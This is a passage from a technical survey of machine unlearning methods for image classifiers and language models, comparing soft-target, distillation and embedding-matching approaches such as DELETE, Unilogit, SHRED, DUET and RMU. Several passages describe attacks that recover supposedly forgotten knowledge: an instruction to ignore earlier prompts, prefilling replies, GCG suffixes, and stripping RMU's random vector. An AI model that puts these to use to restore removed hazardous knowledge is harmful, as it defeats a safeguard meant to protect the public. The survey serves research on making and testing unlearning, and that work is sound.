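| Renormalised target | 0% | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Equal-shares target | 0% | 35.8% | 32.8% | 31.4% |

The renormalised target sets BMW to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, so the garbage truck remains 20 times as likely as the carrot. The uniform target makes the two equally likely. The equal-shares target splits BMW's 93.4% evenly among the other three classes, which keeps their order but makes them almost equally likely.

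A student can reach the renormalised target by lowering the BMW logit alone and leaving the garbage truck, bicycle and carrot logits at 2, 1 and −1. To reach the uniform target, it must also remove the gaps between those three logits. With forward KL and the uniform target, the first update raises the carrot logit the most, with a gradient of −0.25 compared with −0.20 for the garbage truck. With the renormalised target, the gradient is −0.03 for the carrot and −0.66 for the garbage truck. The student uses many of the same weights to classify photos of actual trucks and carrots, so removing the gaps can damage retained classes too.

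*WSS-CL* (Tran and Le, 2025) uses the uniform target with reverse KL, KL(student || uniform), which equals log K minus the entropy of the student's output. Minimising this loss pushes the student's output towards equal probability for every class. On the BMW photo, the loss's initial gradient on the BMW logit is 0.21, compared with 0.68 for forward KL to the same target.

The deleted set was a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photos. The final model misclassified 4.5% of them, close to the retrained model's 5.4%. On CIFAR-100 the forget errors were also close, at 25.1% for the final model and 23.5% for the retrained one, but the final model's test accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 74.4% for the retrained model. These results don't isolate the effect of the uniform target, because the full method also trains on the embeddings and the retain labels, and limits which weights can change. The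 retrained model classifies about 95% of the deleted CIFAR-10 photos correctly, so its predictions on them are far from uniform. The later stages of the method presumably undo much of the flattening.

*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) uses the equal-shares target with forward KL and no retain data. When a ResNet-18 forgot one class of TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photos, its accuracy on that class fell to 0% and its retain accuracy was 66.5%, close to the retrained model's 66.3%. The method did much worse at forgetting individual photos. Forgetting 500 random CIFAR-10 photos lowered test accuracy from 95.3% to 82.5%. Zero is a poor target for the true class here, because thousands of similar photos remain in the retain set.

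### DELETE: keeping the ratios between the other classes

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the renormalised target. Its method, DELETE, forgets whole classes and trains only on the forget set. For each photo, a frozen copy of the original model computes the logits. DELETE then replaces the forgotten class's logit with −∞ and uses the softmax of the result as the target.

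They justify this by splitting the loss. Let u be the forgotten class, p the target and q the student's output. Write p̂ and q̂ for the probabilities of the other classes after dividing each set by its sum. Then

KL(p || q) = KL( [p_u, 1 − p_u] || [q_u, 1 − q_u] ) + (1 − p_u) · KL(p̂ || q̂)

The first term compares only how much probability goes to the forgotten class, and the second compares how the rest is divided among the other classes. Zhou and colleagues call them the forgetting loss and the retention loss. Unlike the retain loss in the two-part objective, the retention loss applies to forget photos. The split comes from writing p_k as (1 − p_u) · p̂_k for each k other than u, doing the same for q_k, and separating the logarithms.

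With p_u = 0, the forgetting loss becomes −log(1 − q_u), which is zero only when the student gives the forgotten class no probability. On the BMW photo, it starts at 2.72. The retention loss starts at zero because the student is still the original model, and it rises only if training changes the ratios between the other classes' probabilities. With the uniform target, the forgetting loss starts at 1.49 and the retention loss at 0.44. The 0.44 comes entirely from the original model's unequal probabilities for garbage truck, bicycle and carrot, whose ratios DELETE would keep.

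Methods that assign a wrong label train the student to discard what the original model knew about the remaining classes. If the new label is garbage truck, the loss is −log(1 − q_u) − log q̂_truck, and its second term reaches zero only when bicycle and carrot have no probability. The loss therefore supervises those classes, so Zhou and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that these methods leave them unsupervised.

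They tested how much the ratios matter by raising the target's temperature while keeping the forgotten class at zero. On the BMW photo, T = 5 would flatten the renormalised target to 42%, 35% and 23%. On CIFAR-10, forgetting remained complete, but test accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.0% to 76.9% at T = 5, 30.4% at T = 10 and 18.8% at T = 15. The ratios clearly matter in this setting, but flat targets don't always do so much damage. In the same paper, a student that copied an untrained network, also without retain data, kept 87.1% accuracy, so some of the collapse may come from the training settings.

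The target must also assign little or no probability to the forgotten class. When Zhou and colleagues restored a quarter of the class's original probability, the student still classified 41% of that class's training photos correctly.

### Older methods in a newer comparison

Zhou and colleagues also compared DELETE with earlier methods. The table shows test accuracy after a ResNet-18 forgot one class.

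| Method | Uses retain data? | CIFAR-10, forgotten class | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-100, forgotten class | CIFAR-100, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Yes | 0% | 95.20% | 0% | 77.64% |
| DELETE | No | 0% | 95.03% | 0% | 76.57% |
| SCRUB | Yes | 0% | 94.94% | 0% | 77.41% |
| Incompetent teacher | Yes | 0.30% | 94.98% | 0% | 77.63% |
| Incompetent teacher | No | 18.80% | 87.13% | 3.00% | 71.38% |

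The two 2023 methods are still competitive with retain data, and on CIFAR-100 they beat DELETE by about a point. DELETE's advantage is that it comes close to them without that data. When neither method has retain data, DELETE's lead over the incompetent teacher grows as the model has to forget more. After forgetting 20 classes of CIFAR-100, the model kept 79.3% accuracy on the other classes with DELETE and 55.1% with the incompetent teacher.

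Kurmanji and colleagues had reported a much wider gap between the two older methods. When they removed one CIFAR-100 class from a larger network, SCRUB forgot it completely, while the incompetent teacher left 36% of that class's photos correctly classified after one epoch and 15% after ten. The incompetent teacher also raised the retain error to about 8%, compared with 0.8% for SCRUB. But Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own version of the incompetent teacher and used a temperature of 4, where Chundawat and colleagues had used 1, so the gap may be due as much to the settings as to the method.

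SCRUB ranks lower on stricter tests. Georgiev and colleagues compared the distributions of outputs for individual photos and found that earlier methods, including SCRUB, often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

### Do retrained models keep the same ratios?

DELETE assumes that a model trained without BMWs would divide its probability among the other classes as the original model does. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that retrained models favour classes similar to the missing one more strongly than the original does. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles classifies most of them as trucks. The original model probably favours trucks less because it had to learn to tell cars from trucks, which lowered the truck logit on car photos, whereas the retrained model never learned that distinction.

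An attack based on this difference trains a small classifier to tell trucks from the other retained classes using only the model's truck logit, then measures how many automobile photos it labels as trucks. The share was 90.1% for retrained models and 9.7% for SCRUB, so the attack easily distinguishes the two. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, usually a weak unlearning method, scored 76.7%.

Their remedy is to tilt the renormalised target towards similar classes:

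q*_k ∝ p̂_k · exp(β · s_k)

Here s_k is the similarity between class k and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 this is the renormalised target. If the similarities to BMW were 1 for garbage truck, 0.5 for bicycle and 0 for carrot, β = 1 would change the renormalised target from 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% to 80.6%, 18.0% and 1.5%. A student trained on tilted targets scored 83.6% on the attack, closer to the retrained models than any other method tested. The comparison doesn't include DELETE, so it doesn't separate the effect of the tilt from that of renormalising.

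### What the targets leave open inside the network

All these targets are probabilities, so the loss doesn't constrain the internal layers directly. With the renormalised target, adding a very large negative constant to the forgotten class's logit in the output head would bring the loss to zero without changing any embeddings. The classifier would never answer "BMW" again, but its embeddings would still distinguish BMWs from other cars exactly as before.

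Zhou and colleagues ruled out this shortcut in one experiment by freezing the output head, so that only the layers below it could change. DELETE still reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0%, with 95.4% on the other classes. The incompetent teacher, without retain data, left accuracy at 24.8% on the forgotten class and 81.5% on the others. DELETE can therefore forget by changing the final embedding. But traces of the class could remain in the earlier layers and in directions that don't affect the KL divergence.

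## How are soft targets used to make a language model forget?

A language model produces a new set of probabilities for every token it writes, while an image classifier produces only one set per photo. Most of the language model's sets have little to do with the fact it should forget. In TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors, one answer is "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi." Only "Karachi" reveals anything private. A model that had never read about Ameen would still need "was born in" to write the sentence.

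During unlearning, the student usually processes the answer from the forget set one token at a time. The loss compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at each position and adds up the results. The teacher must therefore provide a sensible target for "was" as well as for "Karachi".

Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the forget set, which lowers the probability of every token in the answer. *RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model unlearned this way, when asked where Ameen was born, produced broken pieces of her name instead of a sentence. A soft target can lower the probability of "Karachi", the birthplace, without changing the probabilities of the other tokens in the sentence, but only if the method can identify which tokens to lower.

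### Lowering the logit of the next token

The simplest teacher is the original model with one logit changed at each position. UnDIAL, a method from 2024 that Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, describe and build on, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of whichever token comes next in the forget text:

z_k(teacher) = z_k(original) − γ

The other logits stay the same. Subtracting γ divides the token's odds by e^γ, so the target changes least where the model has memorised the text best. With γ = 4, a token at 90% probability falls to 14%, but one at 99.9% falls only to 95%.

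Unilogit fixes the target probability instead of the size of the subtraction. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it sets the next token's logit to

z_k(teacher) = log( Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j) / (V − 1) )

which gives that token a probability of exactly 1/V. For Llama 2, with its 32,000 tokens, this is about 0.003%. The ratios between the other tokens don't change, so the target is almost the same as the renormalised one that DELETE uses for image classes.

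Unilogit also computes its targets from the student's current weights, while UnDIAL computes them once from the original model. Vasilev and colleagues reason that if unlearning is working, the student gets closer to the retrained model at every step, and so do targets computed from the student. But any accidental change in the other tokens' ratios also carries over into the targets, so the forget loss can't correct it. When they have retain data, they add a KL term on it to keep the student close to the original model.

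Unilogit and UnDIAL were both tested on RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people, with no retain data for training. Llama 3.1 8B started with a score of 68.4 on questions about the people to forget and 77.5 on questions about related topics. Unilogit reduced the first score to 20.4 and the second to 65.7. UnDIAL never got the first score below 56.9. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular method that has no soft targets, reduced the first score to 19.3, close to Unilogit's result, but lowered the second to 60.0.

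Lowering the probability of a single token can also leave close variants of it likely. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" and prompted it with the start of a sentence about Ameen's birthplace. Its most likely completion was "Karachi", followed by "karachi". A target that lowered only "Karachi" would shift much of its probability to "karachi".

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, measured how much private information such targets still contain. They trained a model that had never seen the private data on the targets alone, then asked it the forget questions. The model learned a substantial amount of private information from UnDIAL's targets. Gu, Zeng and colleagues also varied the strength of UnDIAL and of a method that smooths the teacher's attention. Targets with less private information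 led to better forgetting, while targets further from the original output did more harm to the model's performance on everything else.

Their own remedy switches off the teacher's strongest activations at names and image tokens before the teacher produces the targets. They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reads text and images, with 10% of the private data to forget. The UnDIAL student still gave the private keywords for 30% of the image questions and 34% of the text questions. The new method reduced these to 9% and 7%, but the student then answered only 57% of the text questions in the retain set correctly, compared with 74% for UnDIAL.

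### Choosing which positions to change

UnDIAL and Unilogit lower the target probability of the next token at every position, including words like "was" and "born". A model retrained without the forget data would still give those words a high probability, so the target is wrong at those positions. Vasilev and colleagues list this equal treatment of tokens as a limitation of Unilogit.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, pick out the positions that probably carry the fact. Their method needs no retain set and works as follows:

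1. Run the original model over the forget text and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next.
2. Leave out the question or the first few tokens, where probabilities are low only because the model has too little context.
3. Mark the half of the remaining positions with the lowest probabilities as forget positions.
4. At the forget positions, set the actual token's target probability to zero and renormalise the rest. At all other positions, keep the original output as the target.

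The loss is forward KL, summed over both kinds of position:

Loss = Σ_t KL( target_t || student_t )

To save memory, each term covers only the K most probable tokens. (Hu and colleagues write that they choose these K tokens after removing the forgotten one. Taken literally, this would leave nothing to learn, because the student starts as a copy of the teacher and already has the right ratios between the remaining tokens. Their code presumably keeps the forgotten token in the comparison.)

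A token's low probability is a reasonable sign that it is part of a fact, since a model learns to predict "was born in" from all its training data but "Karachi" from only a few documents. Hu and colleagues argue that factual tokens still have lower probabilities than common phrases even when the model has memorised a text so well that every token has a high probability. The cut-off is crude, though, because it treats half of every text as private, however many facts the text contains.

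The unchanged positions act as a retain set because the student must still predict ordinary English there. Hu and colleagues varied the share of forget positions on TOFU from 10% to 100% and found the best compromises between forgetting and general ability at 50% to 75%. At 100%, which they describe as essentially UnDIAL, the student forgot the most but also lost the most general ability.

When paraphrases must go too, a stronger version removes all the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability. This would remove "karachi", but also Lahore and any other plausible wrong answer.

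One of their sample replies shows how a fact can partly survive. The correct birth date of another TOFU author, Rajeev Majumdar, is June 9, 1951. The retrained model gave August 12, 1971. The SHRED student replied, "The celebrated Author was born on March 25, 1951." Hu and colleagues count this as forgotten, although the year is correct. The match could be luck, or it could result from the training, which teaches the student to avoid the true year only when it follows "June 9". In this reply, the year follows "March 25".

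### Prompting the teacher to act as if it did not know

A capable language model can often follow an instruction to behave as though it had never heard of something. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, use this to build a teacher without changing any logits by hand. The teacher is the original model with an instruction in front of each question, for example to answer without any knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The student gets the question alone and learns to produce the teacher's logits:

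Loss = Σ_{i in top K} H( z_i(student, question) − z_i(original, instruction + question) )

The sum covers the K tokens with the highest teacher logits, where K is normally 1,000. H is the Huber loss, which is squared error for small differences and grows linearly for large ones. DUET's loss is therefore closer to logit MSE than to KL divergence. It compares the two models at only one position, the first token of the reply.

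The training data for forgetting Harry Potter were 100 questions about the books, with no answers, and a similar number on other subjects. Training lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on 500 new questions about the books from 40.0 to 6.0, close to the prompted teacher's 4.5, and its score on unrelated questions from 84.3 to 78.3. The scores are ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answers, out of 100.

Unlike an instruction left in the prompt, the student's forgetting is hard for a user to cancel. When both models were told to ignore earlier instructions, the prompted teacher's score on the books rose to 37.6, while the student's rose only to 7.3.

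The quality of the instruction given to the teacher matters a lot. When the teacher was told to refuse every question, the student scored 25.6 on the books, and its score on unrelated questions fell to 50.5. Even with the best teacher, the student is not trained to behave like a retrained model. After DUET, its most likely first tokens include "None" and "Unfortunately", whereas a model that had never been trained on the books might well guess.

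### Comparing two models to find what to remove

The forget set itself can reveal which tokens to lower. RKLD, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains the original model further on the forget set and looks at which logits rise. The teacher lowers those logits in proportion:

z(teacher) = z(original) − α · max( 0, z(strengthened) − z(original) )

"Strengthened" refers to the model with the extra training, and α was 8 in their experiments. If more training on Ameen's biography raises "Karachi" but not "Lahore", the teacher lowers only "Karachi". When used directly as an unlearned model, this teacher did badly on both forgetting and general ability, partly because it failed on reworded questions. The student trained on its outputs did better on both. RKLD did less well in Vasilev and colleagues' RWKU test, where it reduced the forget score to 28.1 but also lowered the score on related topics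 from 77.5 to 33.4.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, compare two small models instead. One has learned from the forget set and the other has not. The difference between their logits estimates how the large model would change if it, too, had never seen the forget set:

z(teacher) = z(large) + α · ( z(small, without forget set) − z(small, with forget set) )

If both small models give a token the same probability, the large model's logit for that token hardly changes. If only the model that saw the forget set gives it a high probability, the logit falls. The correction can also raise a token's logit, which subtracting γ from one logit or using RKLD's formula can't do directly. It could therefore capture some of what a retrained model would output in place of the forgotten answer.

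A developer can apply this correction whenever the model generates text, but this requires running all three models together, which adds roughly 25% to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter helpers. To avoid this, Merchant and Levy distil the corrected output back into the large model, using reverse KL on the forget set alone.

### Does reverse KL forget more than forward KL?

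Two studies have directly compared the directions of KL divergence, both with versions of Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues used the same RKLD teacher for both losses and varied how many of TOFU's fictional authors the model had to forget. Forget quality in the table is the p-value of a test that compares the student with the retrained model, based on the relative probability each gives to correct and wrong answers. A value above 0.05 counts as success, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models. Answer probability is the average probability the student gives to the forgotten answers, adjusted for their length.

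| Authors to forget | Forget quality, reverse KL | Forget quality, forward KL | Answer probability, reverse KL | Answer probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.00003 | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.00000001 | 3.8% | 25.7% |

The p-values exaggerate the contrast, because a larger forget set has more questions, which makes the same difference easier to detect. The answer probabilities still show a real difference. It hardly appears in the text the students write. With 10% of the authors to forget, overlap with the correct answers was 0.32 for reverse KL and 0.33 for forward KL. The difference does appear when the students are given the start of a sentence to complete. For Ameen's birthplace, "Karachi" was still the forward-KL student's third most likely completion, but it was not among the reverse-KL student's top five.

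This result fits the gradients for a single memorised answer, where reverse KL has a larger gradient than forward KL once the answer is no longer almost certain. But forward KL may only have been slower, since both students trained at the same learning rate for at most ten epochs. The comparison also doesn't report general ability, so reverse KL's extra forgetting could have come with a greater loss of that ability.

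Vasilev and colleagues dealt with that last problem on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. They tuned a forward-KL version of Unilogit until it matched the reverse-KL version's score on the retain questions. The reverse-KL version still forgot more, as measured by scores on the forget questions.

The Unilogit paper attributes the benefit of reverse KL to its heavy penalty on tokens that the target makes improbable, but the method's targets allow a more exact explanation. Each target is computed from the current student, so the student and target have the same probability ratios between all tokens except the one being forgotten. If training treats the target as fixed within each step, the gradients of forward and reverse KL at any one position point in the same direction and differ only in size, so the choice of loss affects only how much each position counts.

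With a vocabulary of 32,000, these are the gradients on the next token's logit:

| Student's probability for the next token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.59 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Forward KL pushes hardest on the tokens the student is most sure of. If Hu and colleagues are right that those are mostly ordinary English, much of that push goes toward unlearning grammar. Reverse KL pushes about 150 times as hard on a token at 50% as on one at 99.9%, so it gradually favours less certain tokens, whereas SHRED selects them with a cut-off. This could explain why reverse KL produced more forgetting for the same loss of ability, though nobody has tested this.

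SHRED can't use reverse KL because its targets give the forgotten token zero probability, which would make the loss infinite. It makes the model forget well with forward KL, perhaps because it excludes most grammatical tokens from forgetting. Reverse KL may therefore have a smaller advantage for methods that choose which tokens to forget.

### How much of the distribution should the student match?

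Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, nearly all of which are irrelevant to any given reply. Zhong, Yang and Zhu varied the number of top tokens that DUET matches:

| Tokens matched | Score on Harry Potter questions | Score on unrelated questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Matching the logit of only one token is enough to make the student forget. This is surprising because the student could in principle match one raw logit by raising all its logits equally, which would leave its output probabilities unchanged. Matching more tokens mainly protects the student's other abilities. With 5,000 tokens, most of the loss comes from tokens that the teacher would almost never produce, a problem that also hurts unweighted logit MSE in ordinary distillation.

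The exact number probably isn't critical. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000003 lowered the Harry Potter score from 24.8 to 6.1, a much larger change than any in the table.

Matching more positions didn't help either. A student that matched the whole reply forgot roughly as much as one that matched only the first token (6.1 compared with 4.9 in the same series of runs), but its MMLU score was lower (55.9 compared with 61.5). The first token often determines whether a reply will be a refusal or an answer, so changing it can change everything that follows. However, matching only the first token is weak against an attacker who writes the first few words of the reply for the model.

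Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, tested this attack and proposed a second term for the loss. DUET's loss covers only the tokens that the teacher rates highest. If the student's favourite answer isn't among them, nothing pushes it down directly. The new loss also covers the tokens that the student rates highest:

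Loss = Σ_{i in teacher's top K} H( difference in logit i ) + α · Σ_{j in student's top K} H( difference in logit j )

They compared this asymmetric loss with DUET's and with BiLD, a symmetric loss from ordinary distillation. BiLD takes the differences between pairs of leading logits, turns them into probabilities and adds the KL divergences in both directions. All three students used the same training data and prompted teachers:

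| Loss | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | Unrelated questions | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 70.5% |
| Asymmetric | 2.7 | 78.1 | 12.5% |
| DUET | 3.2 | 74.0 | 12.5% |
| Symmetric (BiLD) | 3.9 | 82.3 | 23.5% |

Zhong, Liu and Zhu conclude that matching the relative sizes of logits is not enough for unlearning, and that the student has to match their actual values. The table only weakly supports this. The gap between 2.7 and 3.9 is small next to the original 32.1, and the symmetric loss kept more general knowledge, so it may simply have produced weaker unlearning overall. Unlike the asymmetric loss, it also uses KL, ignores shifts shared by all logits, and works on pairs of tokens, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The difference in successful attacks is more impressive, but it has the same possible explanations. DUET's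 loss did as well as the asymmetric one against attacks, so the extra term isn't what stopped them.

### How close do the students come to a retrained model?

Vasilev and colleagues computed the average KL divergence between each student's output and that of the retrained model on 100 samples from the MUSE-News forget set. The Unilogit student was closer to the retrained model than the UnDIAL and NPO students. Unilogit's targets also got closer during training. UnDIAL's targets never got closer to the retrained model than the original model already was, and reducing γ only moved them back towards the original. This would be expected if the harm from lowering the probabilities of "was" and "born" is as large as the benefit from lowering that of "Karachi".

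Unilogit came the closest of the three but was still far off. The table lists its benchmark scores alongside those from Hu and colleagues' separate runs on MUSE-News. "Copying" measures how much the model's continuation of a forgotten article overlaps with the original text. The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack. It is 0 for the retrained model and close to −100 when the attack can easily detect that the articles were in the training data.

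| Model | Tested by | Copying | Retain questions | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vasilev and colleagues | 56.6 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | Vasilev and colleagues | 20.3 | 52.3 | 0 |
| UnDIAL, low learning rate | Vasilev and colleagues | 41.5 | 53.0 | −99.8 |
| UnDIAL, high learning rate | Vasilev and colleagues | 21.2 | 26.5 | −96.9 |
| Unilogit | Vasilev and colleagues | 39.5 | 52.0 | −99.8 |
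| Original | Hu and colleagues | 58.4 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | Hu and colleagues | 20.8 | 55.0 | 0 |
| SHRED | Hu and colleagues | 20.2 | 38.9 | −12.2 |

Unilogit kept nearly all the retained knowledge but closed less than half of the gap in copying, and the attack still worked about as well as on the original model. SHRED, which unlike the others had no retain data to train on, matched the retrained model on copying and came fairly close on privacy, but lost about 16 points on the retain questions. Hu and colleagues trained several TOFU models further on 40 of the forgotten examples. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.05 in the retrained model, 0.15 in the SHRED student and 0.47 in an NPO student.

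Merchant and Levy tested their distilled student on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it came closer on all the measures they combined. Each score in the table combines several tests. The utility scores are relative to the original model, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
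| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Corrected output, three models | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Distilled student | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| UnDIAL | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.60 |

When the researchers sampled many replies to each question, the distilled student leaked forgotten answers about as rarely as the retrained model. Another version of the correction, which blocks the tokens on which the small models disagree most, scored 0.85 overall. That is higher than the retrained model's score, so this version is a worse match for it. Its forgetting score was 0.80, compared with 0.53 for the retrained model.

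Merchant and Levy used retrained models that a developer might not have. One of the method's two small models was a retrained model with 1 billion parameters. Producing it took little compute because a model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors in a short final stage of training. An equivalent pair of small models would take much more compute if the facts were scattered through the main training data. The result also depends on α. The corrected output scored 0.59 overall at α = 1 and 0.78 at α = 1.5, but its privacy score fell again at higher values. Merchant and Levy could tell which setting came closest to retraining because they had a large retrained model for comparison.

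## How does matching embeddings make a model forget?

When a model is trained to match embeddings, the loss fixes the vector that the network computes at some layer, and the remaining layers turn that vector into probabilities. A soft target instead fixes the final probabilities and leaves the earlier layers free. With embedding matching, developers don't have to decide which token or class should replace the forgotten answer, but they can't fully control the replacement.

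### RMU: one random vector for all dangerous text

The best-known method of this kind for language models is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which stand in for hazardous knowledge too sensitive to publish. The forget set is a sample of biology papers and hacking-related documents, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

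RMU works at a single layer. Before training, it draws a vector u by picking each entry at random between 0 and 1 and rescaling the result to length 1. The vector then stays the same throughout training. The loss is

Loss = (1/n_f) · Σ_t ‖ h_t(student) − c·u ‖² + α · (1/n_r) · Σ_t ‖ h_t(student) − h_t(original) ‖²

Here h_t is the embedding at token t, the first sum runs over the n_f tokens of a forget text, and the second runs over the n_r tokens of a retain text. The number c sets the length of the target, and α weights the retain term. Both terms are MSE without dividing by the number of entries. The retain term is ordinary self-distillation. The forget term has no teacher model, because its target is the same vector for every token of every forget text.

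For Zephyr-7B, a chat model, Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They updated only layers 5, 6 and 7, and within those only the MLP blocks, which process each position separately and probably store much of a model's factual knowledge. All the later layers and the output head stayed exactly as they were. These are the accuracies before and after unlearning, where guessing would get 25%:

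| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a large advance in 2024. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr left biosecurity accuracy at 43.8% or higher and lowered MMLU scores by about 7 points or more. RMU's average losses were small, but Yi-34B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Further training on the forget texts brought the cybersecurity knowledge back.

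### What do the later layers do with the random vector?

If training succeeded perfectly, every position of every forget text would hold the same vector, c·u. The later layers couldn't distinguish a question about smallpox from one about influenza, and would compute much the same output for both. Real students don't reach this point, but their replies look as if they had. When Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with a question about influenza, it mostly repeated the words "A More".

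*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) recorded the largest logit at each of the 30 tokens that Zephyr generated in reply to the WMDP questions. These logits were generally lower after RMU, so the model was less confident in what it wrote.

The constant vector also makes some attacks harder. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt, using gradients to estimate which swaps would make a harmful answer more likely. When the embedding stays near c·u whatever the prompt contains, swapping a token changes almost nothing downstream, so the gradient is close to zero. Li and colleagues tested GCG on two prompts, one on biology and one on hacking. It made the original Yi-34B answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

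Knowledge can remain in a model even when the gradient is useless. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the random vector as "junk" that floods the model's internal state. Removing it mostly restored coherent replies and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

### Why does the target have to be long?

An earlier version of RMU steered embeddings towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues then found that a random vector of the same length worked equally well, and concluded that the method worked by making the embeddings longer.

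How long the target vector must be depends on the layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that, with a target length of c = 6.5, RMU worked when applied at any one layer of Zephyr from 3 to 10 but failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the forget embeddings started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training barely changed them.

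Squared error pulls an embedding towards a short target as well as a long one, but a long target is probably easier to reach because of how a language model builds its embeddings. Each layer adds its output to a running total. The few layers that RMU trains can easily add one long vector to the embeddings of every forget text. To reach a short target, they would also have to cancel everything the earlier layers had added, which differs from token to token.

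Suppose an embedding has two entries and is originally (0, 10). The first entry lies along u, and the second carries the fact to forget. Suppose also that the trained layers can add to the first entry but can't cancel the second.

| | Short target (2, 0) | Long target (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error before training | 104 | 2,600 |
| Student's embedding after training | (2, 10) | (50, 10) |
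| Squared error after training | 100 | 100 |
| Embedding rescaled to length 1 | (0.20, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.20) |

The last row matters because each later layer in models like Zephyr rescales its input before using it. With the short target, the loss falls by only 4%, and the fact still dominates what the next layer receives. With the long target, the loss falls by 96% and the fact shrinks to a fifth of its former size. But the second entry is still 10 in both cases. The long target has drowned out the fact without removing it, which would explain why clearing the junk brings knowledge back. (Real layers can presumably cancel part of the second entry, so this is the extreme case.)

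Adaptive RMU, the remedy that Dang, Pham and colleagues propose, sets the target's length from the original embedding:

target = β · ‖ h(original) ‖ · u

With β = 5, the value used in the reported results, the embedding (0, 10) gets a target of length 50. A developer no longer has to find a new c for every layer, but still has to tune β. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, biosecurity accuracy was 15.6% lower than with plain RMU. At layer 7, where plain RMU already worked, biosecurity accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. Guessing gets 25% on the biosecurity questions, so the drop below that level is little evidence of further forgetting.

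When Dang, Pham and colleagues made the target even longer by raising c, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell further, but MMLU accuracy also dropped significantly. Layer depth has a separate effect, because later layers were less sensitive to added noise and so take a larger disturbance to disrupt.

### How well does RMU do in newer comparisons?

RMU still did well in 2025. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) applied it at layer 3 of Google's small gemma-2-2b. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 58.6% to 31.5%, while accuracy on four MMLU subjects did not fall. The paper's own method finds interpretable features inside the embedding and forces some of them to fixed values while the model runs. It reduced biosecurity accuracy to 27.2% but also lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects by 3.6 points.

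RMU does much worse in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026). The paper's score multiplies forgetting by general ability, both corrected for guessing. A score of zero can therefore mean the model forgot everything, including what it should have kept.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
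| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

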